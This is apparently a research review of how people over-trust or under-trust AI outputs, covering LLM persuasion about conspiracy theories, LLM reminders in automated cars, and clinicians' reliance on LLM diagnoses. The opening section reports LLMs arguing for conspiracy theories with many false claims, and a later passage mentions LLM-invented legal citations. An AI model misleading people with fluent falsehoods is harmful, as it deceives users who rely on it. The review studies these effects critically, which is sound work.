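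People rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and as containing more new information. Their trust in AI also rose more after hearing the arguments for the theories. Costello and colleagues point out that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so an LLM that argued for a theory was agreeing with them to some extent. People may have rated these arguments more highly because they liked the agreement. The higher ratings did not reflect greater accuracy, since the fact-check found that 26.5% of the main factual claims made for the theories were clearly false, compared with 11.8% of those made against them.

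False claims caused much of the effect. In a third experiment, the researchers instructed the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for the theories fell to 5.9%, and the average rise in belief fell to 4.6 points, roughly a third of what it had been. Arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before, at 11.0 points, so the truth had an advantage under this instruction. Arguments for the theories still raised belief somewhat, since a selection of accurate facts can make a false theory look better than it is.

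The new beliefs were also easy to correct. After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the LLM had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its original level. However, ordinary users seldom receive such prompt and specific corrections, and being told of the deception may have caused part of the drop.

GPT-5.2, the latest model that Costello and colleagues tested, almost always refused to argue for conspiracy theories. Such refusals protect people when someone asks an LLM to promote a falsehood, but not when the LLM gives a wrong answer that it has not identified as wrong and explains it in a reasonable tone.

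## Reminders and warnings in automated driving

A driver who hears "slow down, roadworks ahead" may have only a few seconds to respond and can check the reminder only by looking at the road, whereas someone who reads a doubtful headline can usually look it up before acting on it. Researchers have tested how people respond to false alarms, missed hazards, wrong suggestions and wrong explanations in automated cars. But no published experiment appears to have given drivers wrong reminders written by an LLM and measured whether they acted on them. The claim that drivers over-trust plausible AI reminders is therefore an inference from related studies, some of which found that people trusted the automation too little.

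### Level 2, Level 3 and takeover requests

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the car also monitors the road for part of the trip, so the driver may do something else, such as watch a film. Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in 2022.

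A Level 3 driver must resume control when the car issues a takeover request. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) point out in *How Can I Trust You?* that she must also notice some vehicle failures herself.

Reminders are milder than takeover requests. For example, a car might remind the driver to put down her phone because the road is wet. A Level 2 driver should already have seen the wet road, so the reminder is only a backup. A Level 3 driver watching a film may know about the road only from the car's messages.

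### Acting on warnings and relaxing in silence

Drivers can depend on a warning system in two ways. Compliance means acting when the system warns them, and reliance on silence means relaxing when it doesn't. A driver who brakes at every beep but never stops watching the road complies without relying on silence. Another driver might ignore the beeps as a nuisance, yet read his messages between them because he assumes the car would warn him of anything serious.

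The sensible amount of each depends on how common hazards are. Suppose a car drives 1,000 stretches of road, 20 of which contain a hazard. Its warning system catches 95% of the hazards and gives false alarms on 5% of the safe stretches.

| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| Silence | 1 | 931 | 932 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 reminders, or 28%, are right, while only 1 of the 932 stretches without a reminder has a hazard. The system is right on 950 of the 1,000 stretches, so its maker could truthfully call it 95% accurate. A driver who took that figure to mean that each reminder has a 95% chance of being right would be overconfident by 67 percentage points, making the same mistake as the people who ignored the numbers of engineers and lawyers. A reminder multiplies the odds of a hazard by 19 (0.95 ÷ 0.05), but because the odds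 start at 1 to 49, they rise only to 19 to 49.

If an LLM can write equally fluent reasons for false alarms and real hazards, adding a reason such as "a pedestrian may step out from behind that van" to each reminder changes none of these figures and at best tells the driver where to look.

Complying with a reminder that is probably wrong can also be sensible. Glancing up from a phone takes almost no effort, and failing to notice a pedestrian could be fatal. Overconfidence does more harm when the response is itself risky, such as braking hard in front of a lorry.

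A designer could make the reminders more believable by having the system issue fewer of them. Suppose it now catches 80% of the hazards and gives false alarms on only 1% of safe stretches. It issues about 26 reminders, and 62% of them are correct. But it misses four hazards instead of one, so a hazard is about four times as likely when the system is silent. Drivers might well trust this system more, because most of the false alarms that annoyed them are gone.

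Drivers may not notice how little they know about the road during these silences. In a simulator study described in Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, people driving with automation rated their own awareness of the situation higher than manual drivers did.

### Following a car's suggestions

*Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments closest to the claim about misleading reminders. The experiments involved no LLM, and their suggestions were short scripted messages in a synthetic voice that gave no reasons.

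They first asked 315 people in China to rate the outcomes of possible decisions from −10 to 10. In one task, a car reaches an intersection where another vehicle may be approaching in the driver's blind spot. The system suggests either avoiding it or not avoiding it, and participants assumed that the system was always right. Their average ratings were as follows:

| Driver's choice | System rightly suggests avoiding | System rightly suggests not avoiding |
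|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Do not avoid | −3.96 | 2.77 |

These ratings imply how accurate a suggestion must be to be worth following. Let p be the chance that the suggestion is right. If the system suggests not avoiding, a driver who follows the suggestion can expect 2.77p − 3.96(1 − p), and one who avoids anyway can expect 0.25p + 5.57(1 − p). The two are equal when p is about 0.79. The same calculation for a suggestion to avoid gives a threshold of about 0.21.

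By these people's ratings, a warning is worth following if it is right more than 21% of the time, while an all-clear must be right more than 79% of the time. The invented reminders above, at 28%, would exceed the threshold for warnings. The ratings are opinions about an imagined situation, but the large gap between the thresholds makes sense because a false warning wastes time, while a false all-clear can cause a crash.

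In the second study, 54 people sat at a monitor and pressed keys to respond to suggestions about avoiding collisions, overtaking and choosing routes. Before each drive, the system announced that it was 60%, 90% or 99% accurate. People had as long as they needed and took 3.5 seconds on average. They followed more suggestions when the stated accuracy was higher, but the percentage they followed was always lower than the stated accuracy.

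With enough time, these drivers relied on the better systems too little. If a system is right 90% of the time, the ratings imply that people should follow every suggestion in all three tasks, because they can expect to do worse whenever they depart from one. The drivers may have doubted the stated figures or thought they could spot the wrong suggestions themselves.

A third study, with another 54 people, limited decision time to 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 seconds and always announced an accuracy of 90%. Zhang and colleagues scored decisions by their expected value. Scores fell short of the best possible by 24% with 2.5 seconds and 49% with half a second, compared with 15% in the study without a time limit. When rushed, people followed more of the suggestions about collisions, and more often took the cautious option when overtaking or choosing a route. One participant said he had "no time to think but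 to press what I hear".

Zhang and colleagues call this blind following irrational, but it was reasonable in the collision task because the drivers had been told the suggestions were 90% accurate, which is above both thresholds. The design paired each correct outcome with an incorrect one, which suggests that only about half the suggestions were actually right, but the drivers never saw the outcomes and so could not discover this. The result is better evidence that rushed people rely on a stated accuracy figure than that a suggestion's wording misleads them.

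The researchers also tried sounding three beeps before suggestions only in situations where the earlier drivers had tended to decide badly. Eight people took part. Their decisions reached 79% of the best possible score with these selective beeps, 41% with beeps before every suggestion and 29% without beeps, but the share of correct decisions was only slightly higher with selective beeps than with beeps before every suggestion. One participant complained that continuous beeping made people indifferent to it. That is a good reason to limit warnings, but eight people are far too few to determine how many to give.

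### Errors that people notice

People trust a car much less when they can see that it has made a mistake. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people in the United States short videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each person watched nine drives three times each, with a different explanation each time. For example, when the car braked for a pedestrian, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another version gave the wrong reason, a cyclist. A third also gave the wrong action, merging right. The driving was identical in all three versions, and always safe and legal.

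| Average response | Right explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort with relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

Wrong explanations lowered people's opinion of the driving as well as the explanation. Confidence fell by a further 0.45 points when the wrongly described action would have caused an accident if the car had taken it.

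Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that confidence in the driving fell even though the driving hadn't changed, but the reaction may be sensible. A car that announces a cyclist when a pedestrian is crossing may have misidentified the pedestrian, and a similar error could make it drive badly next time. This reasoning works only if the explanation reports what the driving system detected. If a separate LLM writes the explanation afterwards, the mistake may be only in the text, and a correct explanation would be equally weak evidence of good driving.

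The errors were also unusually easy to notice. Participants could see the road, had nothing else to do, and watched the same drive with the correct explanation. Kaufman and colleagues argue that ordinary people can spot errors in driving explanations more easily than errors in a medical diagnosis, for example. They cite earlier research in which non-experts tended to miss errors in an AI's explanations and believed the system.

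Drivers react to missed hazards too, though distrust doesn't necessarily make them safer. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, put 60 people aged 20 to 30 in a driving simulator. Half also had to search for a letter on a tablet. Each person completed six drives of about 18 minutes, with 15 events per drive. The system handled 93%, 80% or 60% of the events correctly, making one, three or six errors per drive. The errors were false alarms in some drives and misses in others.

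At the two lower levels of reliability, drivers trusted the system less when its errors were misses than when they were false alarms. Trust rose somewhat after correct warnings but never returned to the level seen with the most reliable system. After a miss, drivers took about 0.41 seconds longer to respond to the next takeover request, long enough for a car to travel 8 metres at the simulator's speed limit of 70 km/h. After a false alarm, they responded 0.14 seconds faster, but this difference could be due to chance.

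Drivers responded more slowly to the next request after a miss, which Chen and Liu interpret as a sign that they were less ready to take control. If the miss had only made them watch the road more carefully, they should have responded faster. They may also have hesitated because they doubted the request, since the study found that drivers remained sceptical of alerts after several errors.

The danger of relying on the absence of a warning is clearest when the system misses a hazard. Across all conditions, drivers responded 0.65 seconds later to hazards without a warning than to those with one. When the system was 93% reliable and drivers were busy with the tablet, the delay was 1.57 seconds (6.09 against 4.52), or about 30 metres of travel. This fits the idea that people relax most when a system rarely fails. But each of these drives contained only one error, and some delay is inevitable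 when a busy driver gets no warning.

Ebinger and colleagues found that trust in an automated car can recover completely after failures. Their 40 participants could watch YouTube videos while a simulated Level 3 car drove along a highway, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 at eight points in each drive. In the final drive, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the 20 people who experienced early failures, trust began to rise within 10 seconds after the second failure ended and eventually recovered fully. They watched the road more after the first failure, but by the end of the drive no more than at the start.

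Several differences between the studies could explain why trust recovered in only one of them. Chen and Liu spread up to six errors over most of a drive, while Ebinger and colleagues' car drove perfectly for the rest of the trip after two early failures. Ebinger and colleagues regard slow recovery as a drawback, because wary drivers lose some of the benefits of automation. But a car that has left its lane twice in 15 minutes for no known reason might do so again, so drivers who fully regain their trust within a single drive may be trusting it too much.

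People in that study also responded to risks they could see. In an earlier drive with heavy rain, poor visibility and slight swerves, average trust was 3.77, compared with 5.72 in good conditions. Drivers also took control more often (3.3 times on average, compared with 1.3) and spent less of the time looking at the video (27%, compared with 42%).

### Errors that drivers cannot notice

Drivers lose trust in a system when they notice its errors, so the errors they can't notice are more dangerous. Suppose a car's assistant warns of black ice on a bridge. The driver slows down and crosses safely whether or not there was ice, so a false alarm feels like good advice. A missed hazard can also go unnoticed, for instance if the system overlooks a cyclist who happens to stop in time. Drivers can't learn from errors like these, so more experience with the system won't necessarily correct their trust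 in it.

An LLM could make more errors of this kind by giving reasons that suit the scene but are hard to check. A driver can easily see that "obstacle ahead" is wrong on an empty road, but can't easily disprove "the surface may be slippery under those trees". A false all-clear would be worse. If an assistant says that the next lane is free because the van behind is slowing down, the driver may not look. This is an inference from how LLMs write and how drivers respond to visible errors, and researchers have not yet tested it on drivers.

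*Cognitive Biases in User Interaction with Automated Vehicles* (2025), a study of 34 people in Germany, provides some evidence that explanations make bad driving look better. Participants watched videos, each about 20 seconds long, of a Tesla driving itself. In four of the videos, the car did something wrong, such as overtaking into oncoming traffic or turning into the wrong road. Participants rated whether the car had behaved appropriately, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Their ratings averaged −0.14 without an explanation and 0.56 when text and speech explained the manoeuvre.

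The study concludes that participants showed no automation bias because they didn't agree with the wrong manoeuvres. That was true of the videos without explanations, but the average rating for those with explanations was on the side of agreement. The explanations may not have caused this difference, because only half the videos had them and people could have been responding to the manoeuvres themselves.

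The same people also sorted 24 printed statements about automated driving, half of them true, into true and false by gut feeling. They judged 40% of the bare statements true, compared with 60% of those that explained why something was so, 67% of those with statistics and 71% of those that explained how something worked. The study attributes this to truthiness, the tendency to believe what feels true. One false statement, that animal rights activists oppose ultrasonic sensors because the sensors disorient bats, has the kind of specific detail that makes a claim sound researched.

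This experiment has the same weakness as the videos. Each format used different statements, so the bare claims may simply have been less believable. The study also reports how often people judged statements true, but not separately for true and false statements, so it can't show whether extra detail made people worse at telling them apart.

Some of the figures are wrong too. People judged 59% of all the statements true, but the study gives 53% for participants with a simple understanding of automated driving and 46% for those with a detailed one. These two groups make up the whole sample, so they can't both be below its average. The average for how strongly people felt they needed to intervene is given as −2.06, on a scale whose lowest value is −2. The study justifies little more than running a better experiment, with the same manoeuvres and statements in every format.

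Driving systems built on LLMs can produce plausible errors. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) used language models to give driving commands to small robot vehicles. Adding visual illusions such as shadows lowered the vehicles' score from 57.5% to 10.0%. In some of the failures, shadows hid important visual cues and the model produced "semantically plausible but operationally incorrect commands". These commands went to the vehicle's controls, so the test can't show whether a person would have believed them.

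*LLM4AD* (2024), a review and proposal for using LLMs in cars, avoids giving LLMs direct responsibility for safety because they hallucinate and may react too slowly. Its design uses fixed rules to block any output outside a predefined safe range. Such rules can stop a command to steer too sharply, but they seem less likely to catch a well-formed sentence that tells the driver something false about the road.

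A good conversational assistant might also make people trust a car's driving more than they should. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, a review of research on driver attention and trust, Feng (2026) considers cars in which one assistant gives route advice, explains hazards and helps with control. Useful route advice might make a driver more willing to rely on the car in a difficult manoeuvre, although the two abilities may be largely unrelated. Feng presents this as a possibility to investigate, not an established effect of fluent language. A direct test would vary the quality of the advice and the driving separately, and measure when people hand over control and how closely they watch the road.

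### An LLM that persuades drivers

Researchers have built LLM reminders and tested them on people, but have not tested incorrect ones. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) developed *Driver Assistant* to persuade drivers of Level 3 automated cars to adjust their non-driving activities. It gives GPT-4 a text description of the traffic, pedestrians, road, light and weather, and eye-tracking data on the driver's distractions. GPT-4 decides whether to intervene and writes a short, friendly message. The design principles, based on interviews with 20 drivers, include avoiding commands and not dwelling on bad consequences.

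GPT-4's decisions about when to intervene were fairly close to those of experienced drivers. Three drivers judged 30 scenarios written by GPT-4. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.66 to 0.72 between GPT-4 and each driver, and from 0.79 to 0.87 between the drivers. GPT-4 therefore sometimes gave or withheld a reminder when the drivers would have done the opposite.

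Of the 40 people recruited for the main experiment, 36 were included in the analysis. Each participant spent 20 minutes in a simulator with the assistant and 20 minutes with fixed spoken alerts such as "Construction zone approaching". They could read posts on a phone, type a message, drink water or fetch something from the back seat. The table gives the average number of these secondary tasks in each five-minute section.

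| Road section | Fixed alerts | LLM assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No risk: clear weather, light traffic | 6.31 | 4.51 |
| Low risk: rain, slippery road | 5.46 | 3.66 |
| Medium risk: roadworks, single lane | 5.20 | 3.80 |
| High risk: evening, heavy traffic | 1.66 | 3.11 |

Over the whole drive, people did about 19% fewer secondary tasks with the assistant than with fixed alerts. But in the high-risk section, they did nearly twice as many. With fixed alerts, drivers had almost stopped doing other things by then. Xiang and colleagues describe the assistant's more even pattern as balanced, but drivers should be less distracted when the road is more dangerous.

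The drivers nevertheless rated the assistant as more useful than the alerts and were more willing to use it. Perhaps its gentle tone made the heavy traffic seem less serious, or drivers assumed it would tell them when to stop and so relied on its silence. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it didn't measure how well people took control in an emergency. The paper also doesn't mention varying the order of the two systems, so practice in the simulator might have affected the results.

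### Prompts that keep drivers attentive

The best argument for reminders is that drivers who have nothing to do become drowsy or stop paying attention. Conversational prompts are meant to prevent this by getting drivers to respond. Two simulator experiments, described in NC State's *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* (2025), compared prompts about driving, prompts about everyday matters and no prompts. Drivers chose their own distractions in one experiment and earned money for solving difficult anagrams in the other. A press release of the same title on AlphaGalileo, a research news service, gives "Is the speed limit still 55 miles per hour?" as an example of a driving prompt.

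The driver has to look at the road to answer a question like this, and so may notice if it rests on a mistaken assumption. If the assistant instead states that the limit is 55, the driver can accept this without looking. Questions should therefore make drivers less likely to believe the assistant without checking, although the experiments weren't designed to test this.

There is some evidence that conversation keeps drivers alert. ETSC's *New study shows in-car voice assistants could help prevent drowsy driving crashes* (2025) summarises an experiment with simulated late-night drives. Repeating phrases or answering questions worked better than just listening to the assistant. Drivers who responded felt less sleepy, kept a steadier position in the lane and paid more attention to the road.

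In *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested an LLM assistant called Zoe in a real Level 3 prototype on a closed track, with a safety driver on board. Forty people took a monotonous drive of nearly an hour and watched videos for much of it. Near the end, Zoe talked to 25 of them for two minutes, asking questions such as whether they had noticed any wildlife. People found the conversation helpful for staying alert. They also had to respond to a takeover request on the last lap, but the paper doesn't analyse how well they did.

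Cockram and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study that measured safety more directly. Its voice agent played recorded hazard alerts, mock reminders and general conversation every three minutes, and people who heard it were 39% more likely to complete a takeover successfully. The researchers supplied the recordings, so this benefit didn't depend on an LLM assessing road conditions correctly.

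Prompts can also give a false impression that a driver is ready. Feng gives the example of a driver who pauses a film at the car's request, glances up and replies, "I'm ready." She may have understood the roadworks ahead, or she may only be doing what the car asked. Asking her which lane is open would be a better check, but Feng warns that answering can take attention and time she needs for the manoeuvre.

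## Who accepts wrong outputs, and who rejects right ones

The same person can accept wrong outputs and reject right ones. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured reliance in one group of 46 physicians and found both mistakes. Each physician answered 16 dermatology questions, saw the answer and citations of an LLM that searches medical texts, and could then change their own answer. Physicians gave up their answer in 17 (35%) of the 48 cases where they were right and the LLM was wrong. They failed to adopt the LLM's answer in 61 (36%) of the 171 cases where it was right and they were wrong.

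The physicians' accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the LLM helped more than it harmed. How often people accept wrong outputs or reject right ones may depend on their experience with AI, their knowledge of the subject, the time they have and whether they can check the answer.

### Earlier experience of correct outputs

Someone who has mostly seen right outputs from a system has some reason to expect the next one to be right. *Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024) studied this with a quiz modelled on a television show. Visitors to a machine-learning conference and to a public mathematics day, the latter mostly high-school students, played 314 games. They could ask for hints from Llama-2-70B, a model now long out of date, and knew that some hints were misleading. Half the time, when a player answered without a hint, the game showed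 a prompt to confirm the answer, along with a hint for a different one.

Players chose the hinted answer after 459 of the 1,373 misleading hints, or 33%. Some of these matches must be coincidence, since a player who ignored the hint and guessed among the four options would pick the hinted one a quarter of the time. The effect is clearer when the hint appeared after a right first choice. Players then switched to the wrong answer about 17% of the time, though the question "Are you sure?" may have caused some of those switches by itself.

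Players who had seen a larger share of truthful hints followed hints more often and were less likely to reject misleading ones. Both effects were about 7 percentage points per standard deviation, if that is how the study normalised its data. Wilczyński and colleagues call following a hint "trust", but this report calls it reliance. The second effect is largely the first measured on misleading hints alone, so it doesn't show that players became worse at telling good hints from bad ones.

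Another possible explanation is the game's design. If a player gave the right answer without a hint, any hint they saw afterward had to be misleading, because all the remaining answers were wrong. Knowledgeable players therefore tended to see fewer truthful hints, and they would have been better at rejecting misleading hints anyway.

A newer study gives no clear evidence that a run of right outputs makes people careless. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short fictional cases with recommendations written by GPT-4. The first four recommendations were right and the next two were wrong. Of the 68 participants, 28 (41%) accepted the first wrong recommendation, which was below the 50% acceptance rate for wrong recommendations overall. In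 one of the two sets of cases, average trust fell from 5.38 to 3.56 on a seven-point scale at the first wrong recommendation, before participants learned that it was wrong. The case with that recommendation may have been easier than the others.

Habitual use of AI may matter more than a short run of right answers. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, showed 338 students and 563 online workers a hospital's discharge instructions next to a version by GPT-4o. They randomly assigned people to an accurate version or one with altered medical details (three for the students, six for the workers). Participants rated their trust in the AI's text and how much they depended on generative AI in general, both on a scale from 1 to 5. The study measured trust in the text, not whether people relied on it.

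Workers with average dependency trusted the accurate text 0.20 points more than the altered one. This difference shrank by 0.46 points for each extra point of dependency, so it would disappear for someone less than half a point above the average. More dependent students also distinguished less between accurate and altered texts.

But the researchers couldn't randomly assign dependency, and their trust scale for workers included general statements such as "I trust AI tools". A person who tends to agree with any statement would score high on both dependency and trust, and would rate accurate and altered texts much the same. Ahmed and colleagues found only about 1% of people gave the same answer to every question, but milder forms of this habit are harder to detect.

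### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Chanda and colleagues warn that a system can raise average accuracy while making its remaining errors harder to catch. One reason is that checking becomes less rewarding. Suppose a nurse can check an AI-written medication summary in one minute. If 200 of every 1,000 summaries are wrong, she finds an error about every five minutes. If only 5 are wrong, she finds one about every 200 minutes and may reasonably decide to spend the time on something else.

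She would then accept a larger share of the wrong summaries but fewer of them in total. If she caught 80% of the 200 errors, 40 would remain. If she stopped checking and caught none of the 5, 5 would remain. The share of wrong outputs that people accept therefore can't show by itself whether a better system has made them safer. The improvement could still do harm if it made her stop checking the rare summaries where a mistake is fatal.

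No one appears to have tested this directly with a 2025 or 2026 model by varying how often it is right. Comparing separate studies gives weak evidence. Quiz players gave up a right first answer 17% of the time, compared with 35% for physicians. The players knew that some hints were misleading, and more than half of the hints they saw were misleading. The physicians had no such warning, and their LLM was right on about 87% of the questions. But the physicians also faced harder subject matter and saw citations, and either could explain the difference.

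People can accept wrong outputs even when errors are common. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026), 114 students had access to GPT-5.4 for 24 short problems in reasoning, reading data and judging sources. They answered each problem, discussed it with the LLM and then gave a final answer. The LLM's final recommendation was wrong a third of the time, and students learned after each problem whether they had been right. They still accepted 62.4% of the wrong recommendations, a measure of over-reliance. An error rate of one third is surprisingly high for a 2026 model on short problems with four options, and the paper doesn't explain it.

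The clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study also learned after every case whether the recommendation had been right. More than half of the recommendations were wrong, and the clinicians still accepted half of the wrong ones. Users who know that a system often fails have reason to be careful, but they still have to work out which answers to reject.

### Subject knowledge

Knowing the subject gives people a reason to reject a particular answer, but even experts often follow wrong advice. The clearest figures come from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

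| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right. Even very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. This is evidence about reliance, although the comparison also includes any help radiologists got from right suggestions. The suggestions were simulated and came without the fluent explanations that an LLM would provide.

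Experience may have helped the clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study too. Overall, participants trusted wrong recommendations 0.77 points less than right ones. This gap was about 0.70 points wider among people with more than ten years of experience and 0.33 points narrower for cases that participants found difficult. These results about trust were exploratory. The participants came from a paid online panel, and no one checked their reported credentials.

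Lower trust did not reliably prevent acceptance, perhaps because many participants had no better diagnosis to offer.

Knowing about AI seems to protect people less than knowing the subject does. In the quiz, visitors to the machine-learning conference were no better at rejecting misleading hints than visitors to the mathematics day, and neither age nor education made a significant difference. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult GPT-4o on six fictional cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did, and those whose version contained deliberate errors had significantly lower diagnostic scores. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may still have given some protection.

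Among Ren's students, the odds of accepting a wrong recommendation were about 19% lower for each standard deviation increase in self-rated AI literacy and about 20% higher for each standard deviation increase in previous AI use. These are correlations, but they suggest that using AI a lot is different from understanding its limits, even if the two often go together.

### Time pressure

The evidence that time pressure makes people accept more wrong LLM outputs is weak. Choudhury and colleagues randomly assigned half their participants to cases with a 45-second limit each and half to cases without a limit. Among decisions made in time, participants with a limit accepted 54% of wrong recommendations and 89% of right ones, compared with 49% and 85% for those without a limit. We would expect this if time pressure made people accept more recommendations, whether right or wrong.

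The comparison can't isolate time pressure, however, because the two groups judged different cases. The group with a time limit also had many more people with over ten years of experience (25 of 34, against 13 of 34). Participants also ran out of time on 50 decisions, which the study counts as rejections. This almost removes the difference for wrong recommendations (50.5% against 49.5%). A better experiment would use the same cases with and without a time limit.

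In the driving experiments, people with only half a second to decide did follow more suggestions about collisions. Those suggestions were a few words long. An LLM's answer can be much longer, so a hurried reader may not reach the sentence with the mistake.

### Ability to check

People can reject an answer more easily when they can see the evidence against it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to verify.

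People sometimes accept wrong AI outputs even when they can see the evidence for themselves. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked 169 psychology students to diagnose a fictional disease from images of dark and light cells. The correct diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. One group also saw labels from a simulated AI, which were right for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same mix of colours. Students who saw the labels misclassified an average of 2.21 of those ten images, compared with 0.69 for students who didn't.

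The AI therefore tripled the errors, but students still classified 78% of these images correctly against its advice. The radiologists did much worse when the suggestions they received were wrong, perhaps because a mammogram is much harder to judge than a block of coloured dots. Both experiments measured reliance, and neither used an LLM.

People don't always check an AI's output, even when they can. Participants in Ahmed and colleagues' study had the original instructions next to the AI's version and could have found every altered detail by comparing the two carefully. Yet the online workers with average dependency trusted the altered version only 0.20 points less. A lawyer can look up a legal citation in minutes, but lawyers have filed court documents citing cases that an LLM invented. Counting such filings wouldn't give a failure rate, because the count would leave out the false citations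 that lawyers caught before filing and those that nobody noticed. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of filings that lawyers wrote with an LLM.

Programmers can often check code by running it. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 developers work on their own projects and found that the developers later undid, redid or discarded 29.4% of their actions involving an LLM. The developers were evidently catching some mistakes, though people also discard working code when they change their minds. The study can't show how many mistakes remained.

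Citations are supposed to make an LLM's answer checkable, and in Chanda and colleagues' study they helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. When most judged that at least one citation supported the LLM's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. These figures imply that about 85% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones had apparent support. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.9, so apparent support should raise a reader's confidence somewhat.

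The next table shows how often physicians whose first answer disagreed with the LLM's gave up their own answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | LLM right: adopted its answer | LLM wrong: gave up a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians who saw no support for the LLM's advice rarely gave up a right answer, but they also ignored two-thirds of its good advice. When they did see support, they gave up right answers almost as readily as wrong ones. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct, and Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians accept this appearance of proof in place of the scrutiny it is meant to encourage.

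The experiment doesn't establish that explanation, though it is plausible. The researchers didn't vary the citations, and physicians rated them after seeing the LLM's answer. A physician who found the answer convincing may have judged its citations more favorably. The most alarming figure, 65%, also comes from only 23 decisions.

### Right advice that people reject

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice when following it would be better, often after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. The opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, is to give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. Ren notes that earlier research found both, depending on people's experience, the expertise they attribute to the system and how visible its errors are.

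The physicians in Chanda's study lost more accuracy by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice. They ignored the LLM's right answer 61 times and gave up their own right answer for its wrong one 17 times. The reported counts imply that the LLM was right on about 87% of the questions, so the physicians would have scored higher than their 82.6% if they had always adopted its answer. When they disagreed with the LLM and one of them was right, the LLM was right 78% of the time. But a physician seeing a single answer could not have known that figure, and an error introduced by the AI may do more harm than one the physician would have made anyway.

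Other trials have found a similar shortfall. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some physicians access to GPT-4 while they diagnosed written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76% for those with the LLM and 74% for those with conventional resources alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The LLM by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

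The 16-point gap doesn't directly measure ignored advice, because some physicians may never have asked the LLM the question that would have produced it. A more recent randomised trial, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, found that AI help did improve physicians' diagnoses compared with conventional resources. But physicians working with the AI still didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

Physicians may reject right answers because they can't tell where the answers came from. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians' scepticism about LLMs often arose because the LLM didn't show how it had gathered its evidence. This fits the 34% adoption rate for right answers whose citations seemed unhelpful. Their caution is sensible because a physician who follows unexplained advice is still responsible for the patient.

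A trial in real clinics found no sign that physicians copied an LLM's assessments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and the physicians' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it isn't evidence that physicians would catch the chatbot's errors, because the notes would also look alike if its assessments usually matched the physicians' own.

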